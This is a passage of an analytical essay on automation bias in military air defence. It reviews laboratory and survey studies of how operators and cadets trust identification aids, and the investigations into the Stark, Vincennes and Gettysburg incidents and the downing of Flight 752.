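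Later reviews support the general pattern. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined 18 experiments in 2014 and found that more automation generally improved people's performance in routine work and worsened it when the automation failed. The harm grew most when the automation moved from supplying information to choosing actions. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review reports that people made more automation bias errors with aids that were constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. These findings matter for air defence, where a system may be right for months before it mislabels an airliner. The 2007 task was less like that situation, since every target was an enemy and the worst mistake was to pick the wrong one.

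Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied a task in which the operator might shoot a friend. Their participants played a soldier with a combat identification aid, a version of IFF for infantry. The aid shows "unknown" when another soldier's transponder doesn't respond, so an "unknown" soldier could be an enemy or a friend.

How strongly an "unknown" result suggests an enemy depends on the mix of friends and enemies in the area. Suppose 90% of friends have working transponders. If 50 of 100 people are friends and 50 are enemies, 5 friends and all 50 enemies come up as unknown, so an unknown person has a 91% chance of being an enemy. If 90 are friends and 10 are enemies, 9 friends and all 10 enemies come up as unknown, so the chance is only 53%. The equipment works equally well in both cases, but a soldier who treats every unknown person as an enemy would fire on almost twice as many friends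 in the second.

Wang and colleagues varied how often the "unknown" reply really meant an enemy, and told half of their 24 participants the figure. Those told the figure adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to work it out from experience. Participants who trusted the aid more also relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability didn't predict how much they relied on it. In a 2011 follow-up, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson found that the way the display presented the reliability figure also affected how well people used it.

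The experiments suggest that operators should know how reliable the machine is, but a single figure in the manual isn't enough, because base rates change with traffic. The display would have to keep the figure current, and a crew using last week's figure could do worse than a crew with no figure.

Both experiments took place at a computer. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes a more realistic test, in which 12 military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and enemy targets. They wore goggles that dimmed their view to different degrees, and their rifles carried an identification aid that was right either every time or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had significant effects. Twelve soldiers are too few to establish how large these effects would be in combat, but the experiment suggests that an aid's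 errors still affect trained people using real weapons.

### Overruling a better machine

In these military tasks, people risked following an aid that was wrong. Douer and Meyer found the opposite problem when they tested their responsibility model in two laboratory experiments, published in a journal in 2021. Participants classified items with the help of systems of differing quality. Douer and Meyer used the model's entropy formula to calculate each participant's share of responsibility from their actual choices, and compared it with the share a perfectly rational person would have. They also asked participants how much they felt they had contributed.

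The model's predictions correlated strongly with both the measured shares of responsibility and the participants' own ratings. People took over more of the decision when the system was poor than when it was good, and they were broadly aware of doing so. The exception was people who were bad at the task and had an excellent system. They overruled it too often, and so ended up with a larger share of responsibility than they should have had under the model.

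A larger share of responsibility for the operator can be a bad sign. Suppose half of all contacts are hostile, both errors are equally bad, and the machine's d′ is 3 while the operator's is 1. Alone, the operator would make 309 errors in 1,000 contacts and the machine 67. An ideal operator who sees the machine's label adjusts his threshold so far that he overrules only about two labels in 1,000. The pair still makes about 67 errors, and his share of responsibility is 2%. An operator who adjusts only half as far as he should overrules 46 labels in 1,000. His share rises to 27%, which by the model's measure means he has more control over the outcome, but the pair makes 85 errors, 18 more than with the ideal operator.

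The strong correlation shows that participants' share rose and fell when it should have according to the model. This could happen even if they adjusted too little every time, so it does not show that they used the systems well. The experiments also gave participants their own independent information about each item, which made them more evenly matched with the system than many operators are.

Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied how other people judge such decisions. One member of each pair did the task with an automated aid while the other watched. The two broadly agreed on how much the person doing the task contributed. But the people doing the task tended to blame bad outcomes on the system, and the observers didn't take enough account of how good the system was. An officer investigating a false engagement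 is in the observer's position, and may hold an operator responsible for accepting a wrong label even though accepting it was the right decision given the information available.

### Nine thousand people and an aircraft to identify

Most of these experiments had no more than a few dozen participants. But for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented city dwellers.

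Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The first five real rounds hid parts of the aircraft, and the last five were harder. In most rounds participants then received a second opinion and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

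Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. They followed a well-tested human slightly more often than a well-tested AI, but followed the AI more often when both were still in testing. The description of the testing raised switching after AI advice by only about 1.7 percentage points.

It is hard to say whether switching answers 23% of the time is too much or too little. The survey chose at random whether the advice was right, so in a task with two possible answers it was no better than guessing, and on that basis people should have ignored it. But they knew only how the adviser was described, and they were barely better than chance themselves, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing should accept almost any advice from an adviser that is better than chance. Random advice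 contradicts a person's first answer half the time, so if people switched only when contradicted, they accepted about 46% of contradictions. For advice from a thoroughly tested adviser, that rate looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias.

Horowitz and Kahn focus more on who switched their answers. They expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to trust it too much, and people who know a lot to fall in between. Roughly as they predicted, the estimated chance of switching after AI advice rose from 19% to 29% and then fell to 22% as familiarity with AI increased. People who had done well during practice also switched less. Those with a perfect score changed their answer after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those with no correct answers.

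The fall at the top of the curve is the weakest part of this evidence, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions about AI correctly. Switching also isn't an error in itself. Horowitz and Kahn report one result on accuracy, for people who had scored badly during practice. Of the switches they examined, about half of those made by people with little background in AI replaced a wrong answer with a right one, and the other half did the reverse. Among people with the most background, nearly 70% were improvements. Experienced people may be better at knowing when to take advice, or their first answers may have been worse, since someone whose first answers are mostly wrong will improve them even by following a coin toss. Knowing how good each group's first answers were would help to decide between these explanations.

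### Cadets and civilians

The public doesn't operate missile batteries, and training might change how people treat advice. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

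The accuracy comparison uses only the easier rounds with AI advice. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features, so participants couldn't check whether the advice was right.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice (share of all easier rounds with AI advice) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
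| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, minus those who disagreed | −7% | +27% |

The third row covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. Even after adjustment in that row for practice score, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI's accuracy, although more of them found it exciting and thought it had many beneficial uses.

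The figures for how often people changed their answers at all are less reliable. The study's text gives 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, but its tables give 14% and 23%, and the study doesn't explain the difference. The 23% matches the rate that Horowitz and Kahn reported for their full sample, so the lower figures may cover only some narrower kind of switch. Cadets switched about 60% as often as the public in both versions, so the comparison between the groups is probably right, though both pairs of rates are uncertain.

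By the lower count, cadets switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser had been through extensive testing and 4.6% when it was still in testing. The public's rates were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. Paying more attention to a tested adviser is reasonable, but in this experiment it couldn't make the cadets more accurate, because the tested adviser was wrong as often as the untested one.

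Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds and the public in 45%. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't protect them from algorithm aversion. The 44% figure doesn't seem to support this. It is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the cadets' easier rounds with AI advice, and the AI was right in roughly half of those. To have rejected correct advice in 44% of all the rounds, the cadets would have had to get their first answer wrong in almost nine out of ten rounds in which the AI was right, yet they got 77% right in practice rounds. The count probably includes rounds that don't show aversion, in which a cadet's first answer was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer.

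The evidence that cadets are less prone to follow wrong advice is better, but the reason is unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training and education about AI, but accept that they can't prove this. Their analysis gives little support to education about AI as an explanation, because once it separated cadets from the public, people who knew more about AI were no less likely to follow its wrong advice. Differences in effort may also explain the result. The public scored 52% during practice, with no time limit and the features explained, which suggests that many of them were barely trying. People who aren't looking at the aircraft have little reason to prefer their own answer to someone else's.

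The two groups also differed in ways that matching by age and education doesn't correct. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets all came from one academy. The public was surveyed in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets were surveyed in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three years shouldn't matter because identifying an aircraft from a picture requires no knowledge of technology. That is a fair argument about participants' first answers, but less so about whether they then trusted an AI's opinion. Comparing the cadets with American students of the same age, surveyed in the same month, would have avoided both problems.

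A more serious limitation for air defence is that Kahn and colleagues count wrongly accepting an "enemy" label and wrongly accepting a "friendly" label as automation bias, and don't report them separately. The first mistake can lead to a false engagement and the second to a missed attack. Participants' answers also had no consequences for them, and nobody had to decide whether to fire. A cadet who would accept a doubtful "enemy" label in a survey might well refuse to shoot at an aircraft on that basis, or might accept the label faster if a ship's crew were at risk.

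The survey also couldn't test whether people overlook something because the machine hasn't flagged it, since participants in the rounds without advice gave one answer and moved on. The finding that cadets resist wrong advice therefore doesn't show whether they would keep watching a screen with no alerts.

Kahn and colleagues describe their work as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, although the live-fire experiment had already tested soldiers with an unreliable aid, but only 12 of them. Paul Lushenko's 2025 study with the American military was a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people rate hypothetical systems whose features vary. This method can show which systems people say they would trust, but not whether they would notice a system's mistake.

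The aircraft survey did not use an AI system either, since its "algorithm" was a label on a randomly chosen answer. A current system might explain its answer or point to the wing tip it was based on, which could help an operator check the answer or make a wrong one more persuasive. It would also be right much more than half the time. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people make most automation-bias errors when the advice is nearly always good, so cadets who resisted an adviser that was wrong in half the rounds might do less well with one that had been right all year.

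## Three warship investigations: Stark, Vincennes and Gettysburg

Participants in the experiments lost nothing when they misidentified a contact. Investigators of real engagements study mistakes that killed people or nearly did, but they usually have only one decision to examine and already know its outcome. The US military has investigated in detail three such decisions, made aboard the *Stark* in 1987, the *Vincennes* in 1988 and the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which shot down an American fighter in 2024.

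### The Stark expects a warplane to fly past

Rear Admiral Grant Sharp finished his investigation of the attack on the *Stark* within a month. The US Navy (2018) later released his report, which includes a detailed timeline, but blacked out almost all of his opinions. Staff of the House Armed Services Committee held a separate inquiry. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* treats Sharp's investigation as more authoritative, because he questioned everyone involved and the committee's staff interviewed only enlisted sailors.

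In May 1987 Iraq was at war with Iran, and its jets often flew down the Persian Gulf to attack Iranian shipping. Staff officers had told the *Stark*'s captain that a deliberate attack on an American warship was unlikely, but that an Iraqi pilot might well fire at a ship without checking what it was. On 16 May he attended a briefing about the latest flights, and Iraqi jets flew two more the next morning.

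On the evening of the 17th, an American radar aircraft tracked an Iraqi Mirage fighter heading south, and another warship relayed its position to the *Stark*. At about 20:15 the captain told the tactical action officer, who ran the operations room in his absence, to watch it closely. The captain left the bridge for his cabin shortly before 21:00. Distances in the table are in nautical miles, each about 1.85 kilometres.

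| Local time | The Iraqi aircraft | The *Stark*'s crew |
|---|---|---|
| 21:01 | Appears on the ship's own radar | A petty officer has it tracked and prepares to record data for a routine report |
| 21:02 | Still approaching | The petty officer tells the tactical action officer that it will pass within 4 miles |
| 21:03 | 43 miles away | The petty officer asks to send the standard radio warning, and the officer answers "No, wait" |
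| 21:05 | 32.5 miles away, turns towards the ship | Nobody in the operations room notices the turn |
| 21:07 | Launches an Exocet missile | The officer sees the turn, orders radio warnings and has an ensign call the captain |
| 21:08 | Launches a second Exocet | The first radio warning goes out |
| 21:09 | Both missiles hit | A radar operator locks on to the aircraft, too late |

The crew had an hour's notice that the aircraft was coming. They had eight minutes to respond after it appeared on their own radar, four after it turned and two after the officer saw the turn. These figures are approximate because Sharp had to move some recorded times by a minute to reconcile the ships' logs.

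The officer and his team assumed that the Mirage would pass no closer than 11 miles, although the petty officer had reported 4 miles. They knew it could carry Exocets, which have a nominal range of 38 miles, so the aircraft was already close enough to fire when it turned. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon at 21:07 and at first took it for a ship. When he called out that a missile was inbound, his warning reached the bridge and a sailor in the operations room, but not the tactical action officer.

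The officer needed very little evidence to justify most of the steps he didn't take. He could have sent a radio warning, called the captain, pointed a fire-control radar at the aircraft or filled the empty seat at the weapons console, and the ship would have lost nothing if the Mirage had then flown past. Once somebody approved it, a sailor could arm the launchers for chaff, the metal strips that decoy radar-guided missiles, in about 45 seconds. Under the rules of engagement, captains were already supposed to ask unidentified aircraft to identify themselves. The officer seems to have required as much evidence for all of these steps as he should have required only for firing.

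Whether the ship should have fired at 21:05 is a harder question. Iraq was not America's enemy, many Iraqi pilots had flown similar routes, and this one might still have turned away. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes Sharp's conclusion that the ship's weapons, properly used, could have defended it before it took a hit. But they were not ready. The automatic gun that serves as the last defence against missiles was on standby, with a known intermittent fault, and its operator had left for the toilet at 20:50. The captain also believed the ship's state of readiness was one level higher than the tactical action officer did.

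In the same few minutes that the *Stark*'s crew missed an attack, the Iraqi pilot made the opposite error, a false engagement of a neutral ship. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Declares Stark Was Inside War Zone; Pentagon Denies It*, he felt sure the ship was inside the zone where Iran had declared it would attack shipping, and therefore a legitimate target. American tracking data put the *Stark* nearly 20 miles outside that zone.

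### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, then the Navy's newest combat system, which recorded what its radar measured and which buttons most operators pressed. Rear Admiral William Fogarty could therefore compare the crew's memories with the data. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from two of his superiors, General George Crist of Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

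On the morning of 3 July 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz. Four minutes after the ship opened fire on them, Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led towards the ship.

| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said and did |
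|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away, civil transponder code 6760 | An operator labels the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The identification supervisor reports a military code and a possible F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire on an F-14 at 20 miles unless it turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet and climbing | The captain holds fire |
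| 06:53 | 15 miles, about 11,000 feet and climbing | A coordinator starts to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet and climbing | The ship launches two missiles, which hit at 13,500 feet |

The captain, Will Rogers, learned of a possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship had to turn hard at 30 knots to keep the other aimed at them. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the operations room.

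The mistaken identification probably came from an IFF reply sent from the airfield. When the airliner took off, the identification supervisor selected it on his IFF display. The display kept receiving replies from the distance where he had first selected the airliner, and he didn't change that setting for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew on. Radio signals were carrying unusually far that day. Fogarty concluded that a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could have sent the reply, which the supervisor then attributed to the airliner. The supervisor announced code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14s, but Aegis's own record of the contact never contained that code.

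The possibility that the contact was an airliner did come up. The supervisor had looked at the airline schedule when the contact appeared. An officer jumped up and told Rogers it was a "possible" commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, two sailors judged that the contact was a pilgrim flight and said they had told their tactical action officer, who didn't remember hearing it. The captain of the *Sides* also judged it harmless, because it would not pass close to his ship, it was emitting no military radar, F-14s were not known for attacking ships, and similar flights had passed before. As far as Fogarty's timeline shows, none of these judgments from the *Sides* reached the *Vincennes*.

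The ship sent warnings on military and civil distress frequencies. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civil one, because he was climbing out and talking to two control centres. The warnings also did not make clear which aircraft they were for, so the lack of a reply was weak evidence of hostility. Even answering a warning could be dangerous. A month earlier, the pilot of a British Airways flight landing at Dubai answered a challenge from the frigate *Halyburton*, turned as requested, and came close to hitting another airliner.

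Rogers's air defence adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers waited for better evidence because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. Waiting helps only if the new information is true, and over the next minute he was wrongly told that the aircraft was diving at him.

### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation. Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously altered the data to fit that belief. By the end he was shouting his reports, and his superiors accepted them, partly because the officer nominally in charge of that part of the team was inexperienced.

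Fogarty also suggested that somebody confused altitude with range, and the numbers fit this explanation well. Crist describes the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile. The range of an approaching aircraft falls by one mile for every mile it flies, so anyone who mistook ranges of eleven, ten and nine miles for thousands of feet would get exactly that rate. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away. This doesn't prove the explanation or rule out scenario fulfilment, since a man who expects a dive is more likely to mistake a falling range for a falling altitude.

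A mix-up of track numbers is another possible explanation. The *Vincennes* first shared the airliner's track with other ships under the number 4474, which later changed to 4131. At 06:52 an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later remembered the airliner flying at about 450 knots, although Aegis never recorded more than 385 knots before the missiles hit. The old number may explain those memories, but it is a poor explanation for the false altitude reports, because 4474 had left the system by 06:53:45 and Crowe found that the altitudes reaching Rogers were still correct then. Fogarty also found that no two aircraft had shared the airliner's final number on the data link.

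Several people remembered the airliner being at 7,800 feet when the ship fired. It passed through that altitude as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. They had remembered a real reading but put it at the wrong time, and the ship's first written report repeated the mistake. Without the tapes, an investigator would have had several witnesses who agreed on the wrong altitude. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor.

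### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

The *Vincennes* investigation doesn't support the account given by Kahn and colleagues, who use the case as an example of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification and relied on their own judgement instead.

Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another, and Crowe notes that nobody had ever advertised that it could. An operator applied the first label in the system, "unknown, assumed enemy", under a standing rule when the aircraft crossed the coast. Another crew member then typed in "F-14", so the crew never had an "airliner" label to reject.

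Aegis did correctly record a steady climb and a civil transponder code, with no military code. These readings made an airliner more likely but did not settle the matter, because any aircraft can send a civil code, and Iranian military aircraft sometimes did so while following civil routes. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone, so a weaker version of the claim is right: the system's information was better than what the crew told Rogers.

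The testimony of Rogers's air defence adviser comes close to algorithm aversion. He could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he said the data meant nothing to him because "I reacted to people" he knew and trusted. The identification supervisor made nearly the opposite mistake when he believed an IFF reading on his display that belonged to another aircraft. Most of the others had no time to compare what people told them with what their displays showed. The large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude, which appeared only among the figures on each operator's small readout.

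When parts of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the blame fell on sailors who had misread the radar data. That account leaves out two equipment problems that Fogarty wanted the Navy to look at. One display kept picking up signals from the wrong distance, and the screens did not show altitude.

### How much the false report mattered

The senior officers disagreed about how much the report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. He also pointed out that without the F-14 label, the contact would have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way.

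Their disagreement is about how much more often an attacker descends than an airliner does. Suppose the other evidence had led Rogers to put the chance of an attack at 30%. If a descent is ten times as likely from an attacker, the false report of a descent raises that to 81%. If a climb is five times as likely from an airliner, a true report of a climb would have lowered it to 8%. Crowe's view implies that altitude was much weaker evidence. With a ratio of 1.5 in each direction, the chance would be 39% after a report of a descent and 22% after a report of a climb. The altitude report would then change the decision only for a captain whose threshold for firing lay between those two figures.

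Crist has the better argument, at least for aircraft leaving a nearby airport. A departing airliner almost always climbs, and Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is not hostile. Crowe's list of what Rogers could not discount is also weaker evidence of a threat than it seems. The aircraft had left a shared airfield, was flying towards the ship, emitted no identifiable radar and didn't answer warnings. An airliner flying its normal route to Dubai, with its pilot on the usual frequencies, would have done all of these things.

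Rogers also had to judge the base rate. Iran had scheduled ten civil flights from Bandar Abbas for that day, while Fogarty lists eight F-14 patrols from there over roughly the previous week. Counting departures alone, an airliner was about ten times as likely as an F-14, though other military aircraft also used the airfield. But Iranian fighters had taken off from there during a battle with American ships on 18 April, so departures on ordinary days were a poor guide to what might take off during a gunfight.

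The crew's own experience would also have misled them. In the previous month, American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor could easily conclude that the aircraft being challenged were nearly always military. Yet most of the military aircraft were only patrolling, and Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986.

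At a press conference, Crowe said that Rogers never received clear evidence that the aircraft had *not* come to join the battle, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. This puts the burden of proof on the aircraft, whereas the *Stark*'s officers had treated the Mirage as harmless until it did something to change their minds. In both cases the crew's starting assumption mattered a lot because they had little time to overturn it.

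### What the Stark had to do with it

Some evidence suggests that Rogers fired partly because the captain of the *Stark* had not. Crowe writes that after the attack on the *Stark*, commanders received revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them and had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. The United States also warned airlines that aircraft which failed to identify themselves could be at risk. Fogarty's opinions mention the *Stark* twice, once as a thought that weighed on people and once among the grounds for Rogers's decision.

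There is less evidence that the *Stark* influenced Rogers himself. Fogarty's findings list sixteen things that Rogers recalled taking into account, one of which is blacked out. The other fifteen include the recent arrival of F-14s at Bandar Abbas, intelligence warnings about the Fourth of July weekend and the aircraft's reported descent, but not the *Stark*. It may have affected him without his mentioning it, but that is Fogarty's inference.

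The revised rules may also have changed less than Crowe implies. The rules in force on the *Stark* already said "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack," and gave the captain the right and the responsibility to defend his ship against an imminent threat. The main differences a year later were probably the emphasis and the example of what happened to a captain who failed to defend his ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the *Stark*'s captain and weapons officer received reprimands and would leave the Navy. Any captain in the Gulf by then would have known this, but nothing in the investigation shows how it affected Rogers.

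Other captains with the same history held fire. On 2 July the *Halsey* warned away an actual Iranian F-14 without shooting. The captain of the *Sides* watched Flight 655 itself and decided that it was no threat, although it was not heading for his ship. The attack on the *Stark* probably lowered the threshold for firing across the fleet, though nobody can estimate from these records by how much. But the false reports better explain why the *Vincennes* fired on Flight 655. A captain who believed them would have thought an attack likely enough to fire under a wide range of thresholds, including many that he might have held before the attack on the *Stark*.

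The Navy treated the crew of the *Stark* more harshly than the crew of the *Vincennes*. Fogarty recommended no discipline for anyone on the *Vincennes*. Crist gave the air defence adviser a mild letter of censure for not checking what he passed on, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. The outcome came too late to influence Rogers, but later captains could see that the Navy had ended careers over the missed attack on the *Stark* and had ended none over the *Vincennes*'s false engagement, which killed 290 people.

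### The Gettysburg fires on its own side

After the *Vincennes*, the Navy funded the research on crews described earlier and spent decades improving its systems. In December 2024 the *Gettysburg* had Aegis, IFF and Link 16, a military data link. It was protecting the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen that was attacking ships.

TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, released a year after the shootdown. The carrier's jets had attacked Houthi targets for the first time on 21 December, and the Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the *Gettysburg*'s crew expected. Shortly before 2 a.m., the crew mistook an F/A-18F for an anti-ship cruise missile and shot it down as it was coming in to land on the carrier after refuelling other jets. Both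 aviators ejected and survived.

The crew of another F/A-18F, about a minute behind, saw the explosion and then a second missile turning towards them. The pilot lit his afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet.

A jet on its final approach flies low and steadily towards the carrier, as a cruise missile aimed at the carrier would, so the crew could plausibly have confused the two by flight path alone. They might have recognised the jets if they had tracked them all the way back, but the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead was also having problems. The crew therefore depended heavily on IFF and Link 16 to tell a jet from a missile.

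Link 16 and IFF were both unreliable on the *Gettysburg*. The ship had lost Link 16 repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. Its IFF sometimes showed old replies, failed to show encrypted ones or failed to match replies to tracks. The sailors on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working, which was arguably worse than the fault itself.

As an invented example, suppose that a working system fails to show a reply from 5% of friendly jets, and that a missile never replies. A missing reply is then 20 times as likely from a missile as from a friendly jet, and raises a 20% suspicion that the contact is a missile to 83%. If the system is faulty and misses half of all friendly jets, a missing reply is only twice as likely from a missile, and the suspicion should rise to just 33%. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will still raise it to 83%. If the jet's Link 16 report is missing as well,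 they may count that as further confirmation.

The jets' crews knew what the aircraft were, and so did people on the carrier where they were about to land. Somebody called for a ceasefire, but according to TWZ the calls were ignored or unheard. The aircrews were getting conflicting information from the carrier and the cruiser. The *Vincennes* had the correct data on consoles in the same room as the captain, but some of what the *Gettysburg*'s captain needed was on other ships and in the air, and had to reach him by radio in the middle of an attack.

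U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of training together, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a superior is about to make a mistake. The officer on the *Vincennes* who called out a "possible" airliner didn't persist, and the warning made no difference.

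The *Gettysburg* commanded the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. It had rejoined the carrier three days earlier and had taken no part in planning the strike. A crew that helps plan a strike learns when to expect returning aircraft and from where. After a strike, both missiles and friendly jets become more common, and a crew that knows only about the missiles will set its threshold for firing too low.

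The investigators still held the captain responsible. They accepted that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had left him with a poor grasp of the situation and that his team could not help him correct it. But they found that his decision was "neither responsible nor prudent", and that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy replaced him just over a month after the incident but has not published what penalties anyone received.

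### What one investigation can show

Investigations are good at showing how a mistake happened. Investigators found that an IFF display could stay fixed on an airfield while the aircraft it was supposed to follow flew away, and that a sailor could go to the toilet and leave a ship's last defence without an operator. No survey would have revealed either problem. Once investigators have found such a problem, engineers can try to reproduce it, and other crews can check whether their own ships have it.

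Investigations are much worse at showing how often such errors happen. Nobody reviews the tapes after an uneventful night to see whether the crew misread an altitude, so we don't know how often other crews made the same mistake without firing. A Navy officer told reporters that the *Gettysburg*'s IFF problem existed "across the board", in a period when more than 30 surface ships had taken part in sustained combat, and most of them evidently did not shoot down a friendly jet. The fault made the accident possible, but we can't tell from one accident how dangerous the fault was, or whether poor training was more dangerous.

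Even the 150 challenges before the *Vincennes* incident are a small sample. If none had ended in a false engagement, the true rate could still have been as high as 2% per challenge, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, ships issuing 150 challenges a month would shoot down about three harmless aircraft a month.

On all three ships, the captain was busy, absent or poorly informed, and a correct observation failed to change what the decision maker did. These features may also be common when nothing goes wrong. To find out whether they cause errors, an investigator would have to look for them on ships that handled similar contacts well. The *Sides* allows a rare comparison of this kind because its crew watched the same airliner as the *Vincennes*, but the *Sides* wasn't in a gunfight and the airliner wasn't coming towards it.

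*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once we know that it happened. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found in 1975 that people who had been told how a historical conflict ended judged that ending to have been more likely than people who hadn't been told. A reader of the *Stark*'s timeline knows that the Mirage will fire, so the four-mile warning and the "No, wait" seem damning. The tactical action officer had seen or heard of many similar flights that ended harmlessly for American ships. If one in 200 ended in an attack on such a ship, his assumption that the aircraft would fly past would have been right 199 times, and nobody would have investigated those flights. That excuses his assumption but not his failure to send a radio warning, which would have been worth sending even at those odds.

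Investigators can limit the bias by judging a decision on what the person knew, but they have to choose what counts as knowing. Fogarty found Rogers prudent given the information he used, much of which was false. The *Gettysburg*'s investigators called the captain's decision wrong given "the totality of information available" to him. Rogers was also wrong by that standard, since a nearby console showed the correct altitude. The *Gettysburg*'s captain might have a defence under Fogarty's standard if his team had told him that the jets were missiles, so the two verdicts don't show that one captain judged the evidence better than the other.

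A fairer test would be to give experienced officers the record of each case up to the moment of decision, with names removed, mixed in with records of contacts that crews identified correctly. If most of the officers would have fired at the F/A-18F and held fire on the Mirage, replacing the captains would not have helped much.

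## Airliners, allied jets and drones: errors in defending territory

The crews of the *Stark*, the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* were protecting ships. A crew protecting a city or a land base makes the same decision, but often has more civil aircraft overhead and needs permission to fire from a headquarters elsewhere. The evidence about what happened also tends to be worse, because the force that fired usually controls most of it.

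### Flight 752 and the misaligned radar

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran launched about 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops, to retaliate for the drone strike that had killed General Qassem Soleimani five days earlier. Iran expected a counterattack, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which protects the regime, moved mobile missile units around Tehran into position. A little over four hours after the attack, one of these units fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which had just taken off from the city's international airport. All 176 people aboard died.

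Most of what we know about the shooting comes from two governments, and neither is neutral. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) gives Iran's account, which a final report revised slightly in March 2021. Iranian officials had denied for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft, workers had bulldozed the crash site, and the investigators treated the military's conduct as outside their remit. For Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), a team of officials checked Iran's claims using classified intelligence and advice from missile experts. Canada had lost 55 citizens and was preparing to demand reparations.

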